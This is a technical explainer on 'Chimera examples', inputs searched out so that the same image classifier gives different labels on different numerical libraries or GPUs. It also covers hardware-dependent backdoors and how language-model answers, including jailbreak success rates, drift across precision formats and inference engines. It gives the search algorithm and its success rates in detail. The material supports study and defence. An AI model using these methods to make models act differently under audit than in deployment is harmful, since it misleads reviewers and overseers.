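3. On each backend i, compute the gradient of the loss ℓ(fᵢ(x̄ₖ), yᵢ) with respect to the pixels of x̄ₖ.
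4. Average the n gradients, multiply by a step size α, and subtract the result from the unrounded copy to get xₖ₊₁.

The loss measures how far a backend's output is from its target. Möller and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target label. The probabilities come from the logits z₁, …, z_c through the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c)).

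Step 4 subtracts the gradient, whereas the paper adds it in both the formula and the pseudocode. With cross-entropy loss and a positive step size, adding the gradient raises the loss and makes the target labels less likely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) subtracts it when describing attacks that aim for a target label. Adding the gradient is correct in attacks that use the true label and try to move away from it. The error is presumably only in the printed version, since a search that added the gradient would move away from the boundary and could hardly have reached the reported success rates.

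The pixels of the unrounded copy also have to stay between 0 and 1. An attacker could simply cut back any pixel that leaves this range, but Carlini and Wagner point out that this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Möller and colleagues adopt their alternative, a change of variables. For each pixel, the search stores a number w, which can take any value, and sets

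x = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1, x lies between 0 and 1. The search updates w instead of x. By the chain rule, the gradient for w is the gradient for x multiplied by 2x(1 − x). This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for a nearly black one with x = 0.01. With plain gradient steps, the darkest and brightest pixels therefore hardly change.

### Why competing labels lead to the boundary

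Möller and colleagues compare the effect of the different targets to a tug-of-war. A short calculation shows where it ends.

Take two backends that compute almost the same function, with target a for the first and target b for the second. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the target and pₖ otherwise. Averaging over the two targets gives

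- pₐ − ½ for the logit of a,
- p_b − ½ for the logit of b,
- pₖ for the logit of any other class.

All of these are zero only if a and b each have probability one half and every other class has probability zero, a tie that puts the input on the decision boundary between a and b. With more than two classes, the search can only approach this state, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. As it does so, it lowers the logits of the other classes relative to a and b. This helps because a tie between a and b is of no use if a third class is ahead of both. For n backends, the same calculation gives an n-way tie, with probability 1/n for each target.

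The averaged gradient with respect to the pixels can also vanish away from the boundary, if no small change to the image would move the logits in the required direction. The search then gets stuck there.

With only two classes, the formula becomes simpler. If m is the lead of a over b, meaning the logit of a minus the logit of b, the averaged gradient is

½(pₐ − p_b) · ∇m,

where ∇m is the gradient of the lead with respect to the pixels. Suppose that both backends give b a probability of 0.9. The factor in front is then ½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4, and subtracting the gradient increases the lead of a. If a has the probability of 0.9 instead, the factor is 0.4 and the lead shrinks. Either way, the image moves towards the boundary. For small leads the factor is about m/4, so the steps get smaller as the image gets closer.

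The calculation so far has left out the small difference between the backends, which helps the construction. Let m₁ and m₂ be the leads of a over b on the two backends. The two pulls cancel when the probability of b on the first backend equals the probability of a on the second, which happens when m₁ = −m₂. Unless both leads are exactly zero, one is then positive and the other negative, so the backends return different labels. This balance point therefore lies in a conflicting region, a small region near the boundary where the backends disagree.

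Each backend may output the label targeted for the other, but the image is still a Chimera example because the definition only requires that the labels differ. A search on one backend lacks this property and at best reaches m₁ = 0, the edge of the conflicting region.

If pixels could take any real value, the search would be nearly finished once it reached the balance point. With 8-bit images, however, there may be no allowed image close enough to that point.

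### Why the search keeps an unrounded copy

Because the steps shrink near the boundary, most of them are too small to change an 8-bit pixel. Suppose a pixel has grey level 100 and each step raises it by 0.15. If the search stored only the rounded image, the pixel would return to 100 after every step. The search therefore also keeps an unrounded copy, in which the pixel reaches 100.60 after four steps and rounds to 101.

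The steps add up reliably because the search computes the gradient at the rounded image. While that image stays the same, its gradient does too, so each step pushes the pixel in the same direction.

When a pixel changes, the margin jumps, and the new image may lie on the other side of the boundary. If it does, the averaged gradient reverses and the unrounded copy starts to move back. Different pixels pass their rounding thresholds at different times, so the search can visit many allowed images near the boundary, any of which may fall in a conflicting region.

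The algorithm controls the differences between libraries only indirectly, although Rieck says in the BIFOLD article that the group was amazed that they "could be controlled so precisely". The algorithm moves the image to the decision boundary, but whether a particular 8-bit image there gets different labels from different libraries depends on rounding errors that can't be predicted from the gradient.

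Möller and colleagues tested whether it matters where the search computes its gradients. They compared their method with a variant that computed gradients at the unrounded copy and rounded the image only to check whether it was a Chimera example. They used two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), which contains grey images of clothing. Between CPU backends, the original method found about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples as the variant on CIFAR-10 and between 1.1 and 7 times as many on FMNIST. When one backend ran on a GPU, the original method found about 1 to 2% fewer.

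The tug-of-war may explain why the variant does worse on CPUs. Its unrounded copy can settle at the balance point, where the averaged gradient vanishes and the search stalls. The nearest 8-bit image may still be some distance from the boundary, but the variant never uses that image's gradient, so it doesn't move on to another one. With a GPU, the conflicting regions tend to be much larger, as the next section explains, so the rounded image often falls in one anyway.

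Computing gradients at the rounded image also saves time. The search already has to run that image on every backend to check the labels, and it can reuse those runs to compute the gradients. The variant has to run the model on both the rounded and unrounded images.

### Boundary samples, the precursor

Four years before the Chimera paper, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, constructed inputs whose labels depended on the processor. They wanted to help model owners enforce licences. An owner might license a model for particular machines, perhaps with a billing device attached, and want to check that a customer uses them. The exact numerical outputs could reveal the processor, but many services return only a label. They therefore used boundary samples, which are inputs placed at the decision boundary so that the numerical differences between processors change the label.

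The input also has to look ordinary, or the customer could recognise such inputs and send only those to the licensed machine. Schlögl and colleagues therefore start from real test images and try to change them as little as possible. They compare the result to a watermark that records which processor handled the image.

Schlögl and colleagues had already tried a simpler version in their 2021 study of nine Intel and AMD machines. They moved images towards the boundary until the two highest probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁸, or until 300 steps had passed, then checked whether the label changed between processors. They made 100 images this way for each of three classifiers. The label changed for 48% of the images of handwritten digits, 12% of the FMNIST images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

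The *iNNformant* algorithm adds a second phase that uses the other processors. It assumes, as Möller and colleagues do, that the searcher has the model and can get predictions and gradients from every processor being compared. One processor is on the searcher's own machine, and the others are in the cloud, where calculations are slower and more expensive.

In the local phase, the algorithm uses only the searcher's own machine. It repeatedly adds

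c · g · α · sign(∇)

to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so all the pixels with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount, up or down. The step size α is 10⁻⁴, and g is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which makes the steps smaller near the boundary. The factor c is −1 while the model classifies the image correctly and +1 when it does not, so an image that has crossed the boundary turns back. In the two-class case, g equals the size of pₐ − p_b, the factor that shrinks the steps in the tug-of-war. Schlögl and colleagues put this factor in by hand, while Möller and colleagues get it from the competing losses.

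If the predictions do not change from one step to the next, the step has become too small to have any effect. The algorithm then multiplies g by increasingly large factors until the predictions change. It aims for a gap below 10⁻⁶, ideally 10⁻⁷.

In the remote phase, the algorithm also queries the other processors. With two processors, it stops as soon as their labels differ. If the labels match, it takes another step, using the gradient from whichever processor has the smaller gap.

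With more processors, the algorithm looks for an image that exactly one processor labels differently from all the others. For example, if four processors have boundaries at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a line, and an image is at 2.5, the first two label it "coat" and the other two label it "shirt". The algorithm groups the processors by label and picks the smallest group, or either group if they are equal, as here. If it picks the "shirt" group, it moves the image toward the second-farthest boundary in that group, which is at 3. Once the image crosses that boundary, only the fourth processor returns "shirt".

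If such an image is also a feasible input, it is a Chimera example for the fourth processor paired with any of the others.

Schlögl and colleagues tested the algorithm on four groups of processors in Google's cloud, one of AMD Rome and three of Intel generations. They used residual networks with 20 layers for FMNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. Starting from 400 test images per dataset, they found boundary samples for 70.5% of the FMNIST images and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 images. The searcher cannot choose which processor group a sample will single out, but each group came up often enough that repeating the search will find a sample for any of them. The rarest on FMNIST was the group of Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake, with 15.66% of the successes, and about 40 attempts would be enough to find a sample for it with 99% probability.

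One example is a picture of a shirt, which the local machine initially labelled correctly with 95.59% confidence. After the search, the Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors classified it as a coat and all the others classified it as a shirt. Every reported confidence was within about 0.0001 percentage points of 50%. Many of the FMNIST samples were on the boundary between shirts and similar garments such as coats, pullovers and dresses. On CIFAR-10, the most common changes were from aeroplanes to boats or trucks.

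Most of the altered images were so close to the originals that a human observer would be unlikely to notice the change. Schlögl and colleagues selected the best samples for FMNIST to form a set that identifies all four processor groups and has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 70.93 dB. On a scale of 256 grey levels, 70.93 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 levels per pixel, so at most about 2% of the pixels can have changed by half a level or more. Saving such a sample as an ordinary 8-bit image would undo the change in almost every pixel, and the image would probably no longer lie at the boundary.

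Schlögl and colleagues acknowledge that boundary samples would have more uses if they survived rounding to 8 bits. They note that making the samples survive rounding conflicts with keeping the changes small. They also tried ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, and found no boundary samples in reasonable time.

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work to identify the GPU behind a service. It replaces the two phases with a single loss that compares each backend's output with the label the other backend returns. While both return the same label, adding the gradient moves the image away from that label and towards the boundary. Adding the gradient is correct here because the aim is to increase the loss. The method also rounds pixels to whole grey levels at every step, so its results are valid images.

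It found such images for an RTX 8000 and an A100 in 32-bit and both common 16-bit formats, but not in two 8-bit floating-point formats. It found none in any format for an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, because the two GPUs gave identical results.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a variant that uses one target label for both backends. It subtracts the second backend's cross-entropy from the first's to push one backend towards the label and the other away from it. If the two backends computed the same function, the two terms would cancel for every image and leave no gradient. The variant is therefore better suited to large differences, such as those between number formats, than to the small differences between two 32-bit libraries. Giving each backend a different target label avoids this problem because the gradients then cancel only near a tie between the two labels.

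The approach did not work well on language models, whose inputs are tokens instead of pixels. The search has to replace its result with valid tokens after each step, and Zhang and colleagues found that these replacements made the search unstable.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Möller and colleagues compared their algorithm with three existing methods that also end near the decision boundary, including boundary samples and a plain binary search. The binary search starts with two images from different classes, tests a blend halfway between them, and substitutes the blend for whichever image has the same label. Each repetition halves the distance to the boundary.

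The third is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label t. In its most common form, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0),

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and c is a constant. The second term disappears as soon as t has the highest logit. From then on, only the first term matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The result therefore ends up just beyond the boundary.

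The table gives the mean share of attempts that produced a Chimera example for a pair of backends.

| Method | FMNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU backends | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möller and colleagues | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
| Binary search | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 18.14% |
| Boundary samples | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

The paper reports a rate of 13.61% for its own method on CPU pairs in one place and 18.04% in another. The rates for the individual pairs average about 13.7%, which supports the lower figure.

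Binary search probably does badly because it tries so few images. An FMNIST image has 784 pixels, and each can change by at most 255 levels between the two starting images, so the line between them passes through at most about 200,000 different 8-bit images. Each step of the search halves that number, so the search ends after testing at most about 18 images. If none of them is a Chimera example, the search fails, while the tug-of-war can keep trying new images near the boundary for thousands of steps.

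The Carlini–Wagner attack runs on one backend, so it does not favor images on which a second backend disagrees. It also searches among unrounded images and rounds only the final result. If rounding loses the chosen label, the attack repairs the image by changing one pixel at a time until the label returns. This works well for an ordinary attack, where the image only needs to be on the correct side of the boundary. For a Chimera example, the final rounding can easily move the image out of the tiny region where the backends disagree, and the repair does not bring it back.

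Boundary samples failed completely on FMNIST in Möller and colleagues' test, although Schlögl and colleagues had succeeded with 70.5% of their FMNIST images. These results are hard to compare because the tests were so different. Schlögl and colleagues compared processors, used a 20-layer convolutional network and accepted unrounded images, whereas Möller and colleagues mostly compared libraries on the same processor, used a small network without convolutions and required 8-bit images. Möller and colleagues also do not state how many steps they allowed each baseline. Their results support the claim that the new search is better at finding feasible Chimera examples, but do not show that boundary samples are bad at their original task of identifying a processor.

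## How often the search succeeds and how large the conflicting regions are

The averages in the last table come from a larger experiment. Möller and colleagues ran their search on all 15 pairs of six backends for each of three image classifiers.

### Models, machines and attempts

The smallest classifier, which sorts FMNIST clothing images, has two dense layers, no convolutions and about 102,000 parameters. It labels 82.32% of the test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 classifier follows VGG, an older design that stacks small convolutions. It has six convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, with about 1.1 million parameters and an accuracy of 80.75%. For ImageNet, Möller and colleagues used a pretrained EfficientNetV2-S, which has 21 million parameters and sorts images into 1000 classes with 84.2% accuracy.

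For each pair of backends, the search started from 1,024 random test images on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 and from 128 on ImageNet. An attempt succeeded if it found an 8-bit image that the two backends labeled differently within 3,000 steps. All the models used 32-bit floats in PyTorch 2.5.1 and processed one image at a time. Each library used its default number of threads.

OpenBLAS, BLIS, Intel MKL and Eigen ran on the same server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor. The other two libraries need particular hardware, so cuBLAS ran on a server with an Nvidia RTX 3090 and Accelerate on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip. As a result, only six of the 15 pairs of libraries were compared on the same hardware.

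### Success rates

The table groups the 15 pairs by the hardware involved and gives the lowest and highest rate in each group.

| Pairs of backends | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of OpenBLAS, BLIS, MKL and Eigen (6 pairs) | 16–22% | 9–16% | 27–35% |
| Accelerate and one of those four (4 pairs) | 16–21% | 12–18% | 30–44% |
| cuBLAS and any other backend (5 pairs) | 17–24% | 95–96% | 100% |

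The first row is the clearest evidence that a library alone can change a label, since both backends in each pair ran on the same processor. Running one backend on Apple hardware made little difference. On average, the search succeeded slightly less often for pairs with Accelerate than for single-processor pairs on FMNIST (18% against 20%), and somewhat more often on CIFAR-10 (15.5% against 12.5%) and ImageNet (37% against 31%).

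Small differences between pairs may be due to chance, especially on ImageNet. With 128 attempts, a measured rate of 30% could be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. With 1,024 attempts and a rate of 10%, the uncertainty is about 2 points. The perfect score for cuBLAS on ImageNet is less uncertain, because 128 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate for a pair were below about 97.7%.

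On CIFAR-10, OpenBLAS, BLIS and MKL conflict with each other in only 9 to 10% of attempts, but each of them conflicts with Eigen or Accelerate in 15 to 18%. This difference is too large to be noise. The processor can't explain it, because Eigen ran on the same Xeon as the other three. Perhaps OpenBLAS, BLIS and MKL group their sums in more similar ways, but then it is odd that the pattern disappears on FMNIST, where OpenBLAS and BLIS conflict in 21% of attempts.

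A low success rate is little protection against an attacker who needs only one Chimera example and can start from any picture. At a success rate of 9%, trying 49 different starting images gives a 99% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. An attacker who needs to change the label of a particular picture has a harder task, but the rates count only one attempt per image, with one randomly chosen wrong class as the second target. Trying other classes or searching for longer might succeed where the first attempt failed.

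The rates measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not how often backends disagree in ordinary use. Möller and colleagues do not report the disagreement rate on unaltered test images. It should be very low with 32-bit floats, because few ordinary images lie close enough to a decision boundary for the backends to disagree.

### Why pairs with a GPU are easier

On CIFAR-10, replacing one CPU library with cuBLAS raises the average success rate from about 14% to 95%. Möller and colleagues attribute the increase to convolutions, because the CPU backends appear to share convolution code while the GPU has its own. Small differences can build up over the many operations in a convolution.

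The FMNIST results support this explanation. That network has no convolutions, and the search did about as well with a GPU as without one, averaging 19.2% on the pairs with cuBLAS and 19.3% on the CPU pairs. If GPUs caused larger deviations in every kind of layer, the search should have done better on the GPU pairs here too.

A second possible cause, the TensorFloat-32 (TF32) format, would produce the same pattern. Recent Nvidia GPUs can use TF32 to compute faster, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). A GPU using TF32 reads only the first 10 of the 23 bits that a 32-bit float stores after its leading digit, which makes neighbouring values 8192 times as far apart. By default, PyTorch switches TF32 on for convolutions and off for matrix multiplications. *Numerical accuracy* for version 2.3 gives the same default, so it very probably applied to version 2.5.1 too.

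The RTX 3090 is from the first generation of GPUs to support TF32. Möller and colleagues state that they used 32-bit floats with a 23-bit significand in all experiments, but they do not mention whether TF32 was on. If it was, the GPU convolutions used much less precise numbers than the CPU convolutions, and at least part of the jump comes from reduced precision rather than from a different order of addition. Repeating the experiment with TF32 off would show whether it contributed. Either way, the high rates would be real for someone who runs PyTorch with its default settings.

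The ImageNet results are harder to explain. EfficientNetV2-S has only one dense layer, the final one. If the CPU backends share all their convolution code, that layer is the only place where they can differ, yet they conflict in 27 to 44% of attempts, more often than on either of the other models. One possible reason is that the images are larger. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image in three colours has 150,528 values to adjust, compared with 3072 on CIFAR-10, so the search can control the margin more finely. Another is that the CPU backends share less code than they appear to. The three classifiers differ in size, training data, number of classes and image resolution, so it isn't possible to tell from their success rates which of these differences matters.

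### How large the conflicting regions are

A Chimera example might be an isolated point surrounded by inputs on which the backends agree, or it might lie inside a region where they disagree throughout. To find out, Möller and colleagues examined the neighbours of the examples they had found. Almost all of these neighbours are infeasible inputs, because the distances involved are usually much smaller than one grey level.

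There are far too many neighbours to test them all, so the method takes a random sample. For a Chimera example x̄ and a distance d, it repeatedly draws a random change δ whose largest entry is exactly d ULPs. It adds the change to the image, runs the result on both backends and records whether the labels still differ. The quantity it estimates is

V(x̄, d) = E[ 1( h₁(x̄ + δ) ≠ h₂(x̄ + δ) ) ],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, and E is the average over random changes. If V(x̄, 10) is 0.8, for example, 80% of the random changes of size 10 ULPs leave the two backends in conflict.

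Nearly every Chimera example had conflicting neighbours, and the conflicting regions ranged from 1 to about 100,000 ULPs. Between CPU backends, they rarely extended beyond 100 ULPs. The largest regions appeared on CIFAR-10 between a CPU and a GPU, a combination that also had high success rates. Möller and colleagues reported a maximum of about 1,000 ULPs on FMNIST and did not measure the regions on ImageNet.

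The measured regions are probably larger than typical ones, because the sampling starts from examples that the search found, and a search is more likely to hit a large region than a small one. The published curves also average V over all the examples, so a value of 50% at some distance could mean that every example has conflicts in half of its neighbourhood, or that half of the examples have conflicts everywhere at that distance and the rest have none.

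### Comparison with one grey level

In an 8-bit image, the smallest step is one grey level, which is about 65,800 ULPs for pixel values between 0.5 and 1. The step is more ULPs for darker pixels. For example, going from level 1 to level 2 doubles the value and spans about 8.4 million ULPs.

A 100-ULP region between two CPU backends is more than 600 times smaller than one grey level of a bright pixel. The largest regions between a CPU and a GPU span 100,000 ULPs, or about one and a half grey levels. This may explain why the search succeeds much more often when one backend is a GPU. Near the boundary, changing a pixel by one grey level usually skips a narrow CPU region but may land inside a wide GPU region.

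The comparison is rough because the sampling changes all the pixels at once, while an attacker can change just one. Random changes to many pixels largely cancel in their effect on the margin. Suppose that each of the 3072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves the margin by the same amount g per ULP, and that each value changes by a random amount between −d and d. The typical combined effect is then

g · d · √(3072/3) = 32 · g · d,

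which is the same as changing a single value by 32d. By this estimate, a region of 100 ULPs leaves room for a change of 3200 ULPs in one value, or about a twentieth of a grey level. A region of 100,000 ULPs leaves room for about 49 grey levels. The gap between CPU and GPU pairs is as wide as before, but the CPU regions now look less hopelessly small.

The search fails in about 86% of attempts on CIFAR-10. If all the CPU regions were 100 ULPs wide, each new image near the boundary would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being a Chimera example, and a search of 3000 steps should hardly ever fail. Most CPU regions must therefore be much narrower than 100 ULPs, unless the search keeps returning to the same few images or never gets close enough to the boundary.

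Later work on backdoors also suggests that the pixel grid is the main obstacle. There the attacker adjusts the model's parameters instead of the image, and parameters can take any floating-point value. In 32-bit precision, Möller and colleagues made two Nvidia GPUs disagree about a chosen image in every attempt on ResNet and EfficientNet, except on one pair of platforms whose ResNet outputs were identical. On a vision transformer, moving the decision boundary to the image was enough in 56% of attempts, without the further step of amplifying the differences between GPUs. Most of the conflicts survived added image noise of up to about 1,000 ULPs and disappeared quickly beyond that. The conflicting regions between CPU libraries are usually smaller, but these models had been altered to produce a conflict, so the figure may not apply to unaltered ones.

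### Untested conditions

All the success rates are for pairs of backends. Möller and colleagues do not report how often a search succeeds in finding images that get three different labels on three backends. Such a search is presumably harder, because three classes have to be nearly tied at once and the rounding errors have to put a different class first on each backend.

Every pair with cuBLAS compares a GPU with a CPU, so differences in these pairs could come from the library, the chip or both. It is unclear which processor ran the CPU side. The server with the GPU had an older Xeon than the one used for the CPU comparisons, and processor generations can produce different results even with the same library.

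Fixing the batch size at one made the experiment repeatable, but a busy server may group requests into larger batches. The backdoor experiments give some idea of the possible effect. When Möller and colleagues filled a batch with copies of the target image, the share of backdoors that still worked stayed near 100% in some settings and fell to about 50%, 20% or almost zero in others, depending on the model, GPUs and batch size. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Chimera examples.

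Möller and colleagues also do not report how visible their changes are or how far each Chimera example is from its starting image, and their loss has no term that keeps the two close. Schlögl and colleagues, by contrast, reported a measured limit on the change for their boundary samples. Visibility matters more than the exact success rate to an attacker who wants to hide a manipulated picture from a human reviewer.

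It is also unknown how long a Chimera example keeps working. The experiment used one version of each library and did not repeat the runs after an update. PyTorch does not guarantee bit-identical results across releases or even commits, and Cankaya's tests of language models showed that a new version of CUDA can change a model's internal values on the same GPU. An update could therefore move a conflicting region away from a stored image. Examples in the narrow regions between CPU libraries are probably the most fragile, but nobody has measured this.

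The experiments tested only images, but BIFOLD's article suggests that an audio recording or a text document could also be a Chimera example.

### Inconsistent figures and missing replications

The 2025 paper by Möller and colleagues gives two conflicting averages for CPU pairs on CIFAR-10. The 13.61% average fits the individual rates. The 18.04% average, which appears in the test of their defence, matches only the rate for the best single pair, BLIS and Accelerate.

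Their conclusion gives success rates of 8% to 96%, but the rates for individual pairs range from 9% to 100%. Perhaps they wrote it before adding the ImageNet experiment. The conclusion also puts the largest conflicting regions at 10,000 ULPs, whereas the analysis puts them at 100,000. This discrepancy matters most in practice, since anyone who wants to cover the regions with noise has to know their size.

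These slips don't affect the main result, which is based on thousands of attempts and a large gap between CPU and GPU pairs. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest follow-up, the work on backdoors, shares several authors with the original paper. It changes the model instead of the input and compares only Nvidia GPUs. Möller and colleagues have released their code, so another group could repeat the search and check the TF32 setting.

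## Language models whose answers depend on precision, engine or hardware

A language model acts as a classifier each time it generates a token. It reads the prompt and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Under greedy decoding, it adds the token with the highest logit to the text and repeats the process. A thousand-token answer therefore takes a thousand classifications, and two backends can produce different tokens at any step where the two highest logits are close enough.

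Once the two backends' outputs differ by a single token, the model is continuing a different text on each, so everything after that token can change. Most later disagreements come from the different inputs rather than from rounding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a flip between two runs of one model in bfloat16. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the gap between their logits, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the probabilities suggest that the lead shrank by a single bfloat16 step, which left a tie.

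Until their outputs first differ, both backends have the same prompt and have generated the same text. If the label is the next token, the prompt and generated text together are a Chimera example for the two backends. They might not be one if entered together as a new prompt, because backends often use different kernels to process a prompt and to generate tokens one at a time.

The next token is rarely the label that matters, though. Answers that start with "I know" and "I have" can reach the same conclusion. A stricter test uses a decision as the label, such as yes or no, the final number in a calculation, or whether the model refuses a request, so a change of wording alone does not count as a Chimera example. Many published measurements count only changes of wording or shifts in average scores, so they need careful reading.

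### Divergence that nobody provoked

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Each model ran in twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. All runs used vLLM with greedy decoding. They repeated the experiment in bfloat16, 32-bit floats and float16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits instead of bfloat16's 8.

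DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, answered 500 mathematics problems in twelve setups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size. With bfloat16 in all twelve, the texts diverged for more than 90% of the problems, often early in the answer. With 32-bit floats, they diverged for 2.2%. These rates count every problem on which any of the twelve texts differed, so the rate for any given pair of setups may be much lower.

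Accuracy changed far less than wording. On the same problems in bfloat16, its standard deviation across the twelve setups was 1.04 percentage points, or about five problems. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, it was 9.15 points in bfloat16, or just under three problems, and zero in 32-bit floats. Some final answers changed, but these figures don't show how many, because a problem that only one setup solves can offset a problem that only another solves.

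The reasoning models were much less stable than the other two. On AIME'24 in bfloat16, the length of an answer typically varied by more than 9,000 tokens between setups for the reasoning models and by about 100 to 200 for the others. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so their answers had more room to diverge. Yuan and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' two most likely tokens often had almost equal probabilities, which gave the choice of token more chances to change between setups.

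Before the texts diverged, the leading token's probability tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Splitting a model across more GPUs cuts its sums into more pieces, which could explain the effect of GPU count. Yuan and colleagues also offer explanations for the effect of batch size but did not test them separately.

They never changed the software, so their experiment could not show the effect of the inference engine, the program that loads a model and schedules its calculations. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested that effect by running five models on the same H100 in float16, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. They compared five engines with a reference, the Transformers library. The table shows accuracy for the model whose scores varied most, again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,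 on 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 198 difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Software | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 33.33% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 33.84% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 31.82% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 31.31% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 35.86% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 27.27% |

Most of the 16.6-point spread on GSM8K comes from extra prompt tokens and a repetition penalty rather than rounding. Ollama added an extra token to the start of each prompt and, by default, penalised repeated tokens. Removing the extra token raised its score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. LMDeploy also added a token, and removing it raised its score by 4.70 points, closing almost the whole gap to the reference. These differences don't produce Chimera examples, because an extra token changes the input and a repetition penalty changes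 the rule for choosing tokens.

Without these two engines, the GSM8K scores differ by at most 0.23 points, or three problems, but the GPQA scores still differ by 2.53 points, or five questions. Qwen3 4B allows a cleaner comparison of all six programs because its prompts do not use the extra token and the penalty did not affect its overall score. Its GPQA accuracy ranged from 34.81% to 38.89%, a difference of about eight questions.

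Pape and colleagues traced some of the remaining variation to optimisations that engines use to save time. Several engines store the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that start the same way, which changes how sums are grouped. Switching this off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by seven questions in Ollama and lowered it by one in llama.cpp. Scores also depend on how an engine breaks exact ties between tokens. PyTorch picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel calculation finishes first. Changing LMDeploy's rule to match PyTorch's lowered the same model's GPQA score by seven questions. None of the optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores.

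In this study too, reasoning models diverged from the reference earlier than the others. The most striking case is Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama, whose GPQA answers diverged as early as the 12th token, but Ollama's extra token and repetition penalty affected this model too, so rounding may not be the cause.

In a safety test, the share of adversarial prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Pape and colleagues examined the effects of hidden defaults only on GSM8K and GPQA, so it is also unclear how much of this difference has numerical causes.

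vLLM's scores for Qwen3 30B varied between repeated runs, even under greedy decoding. A single difference between vLLM and another engine on that model could therefore come from vLLM's run-to-run variation.

### The effect of random sampling

Many chatbots draw each token at random according to its probability instead of using greedy decoding. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. With sampling, two runs on the same backend may give opposite answers, which can look like a Chimera example. Sampling can also hide a real one. If a change of backend moves the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding may switch from always "no" to always "yes", while under sampling the frequency of each answer barely changes.

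A single pair of sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that two backends disagree. Stronger evidence requires fixing the random draws or comparing frequencies over many runs. Yuan and colleagues compared repeated runs, averaging four per mathematics problem at a temperature of 0.7. Across six setups with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.32 to 0.60 percentage points in bfloat16, depending on the model, and 0.03 to 0.33 in 32-bit floats. On the much smaller AIME set, with 64 runs per problem, one model varied more in 32-bit floats than in bfloat16, which the researchers attributed to statistical noise.

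Pape and colleagues found almost the same spread between engines on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.7 as under greedy decoding, probably because sampling does not remove differences such as an extra token or a repetition penalty.

### When tiny differences vanish or grow

Many rounding differences don't change which token a language model chooses. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines whether they do. They changed a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, by a small amount ε and measured how far this moved the model's last internal state before the logits. They used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in 32-bit floats, and found three regimes.

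For the smallest values of ε, the change disappears in rounding and the output stays the same to the last bit. In one set of measurements on Llama, this was true up to an average ε of about 9·10⁻¹¹. Above that, the change alters a few last digits, and the resulting rounding errors spread through the layers until they outweigh the original change, so the output moves in sudden jumps. When ε is as large as 0.1, the change outweighs the rounding errors, and the output moves roughly as calculus predicts.

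The best evidence that rounding sets the lower threshold comes from changing the embeddings in 4,096 different directions. In exact arithmetic, the model's sensitivity would range from almost zero to 615 depending on the direction, but the threshold typically differed only by a factor of about three. The boundaries between the regimes moved to larger embedding changes in bfloat16 and to smaller ones in 64-bit floats, but the general pattern remained.

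Islam and colleagues also moved one prompt's embeddings to a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied, then mapped which token ranked first at nearby points. Neighbouring points had different top tokens 15 to 16% of the time, and each map contained about 800 separate patches. A smooth function would normally divide such a small map with a single line.

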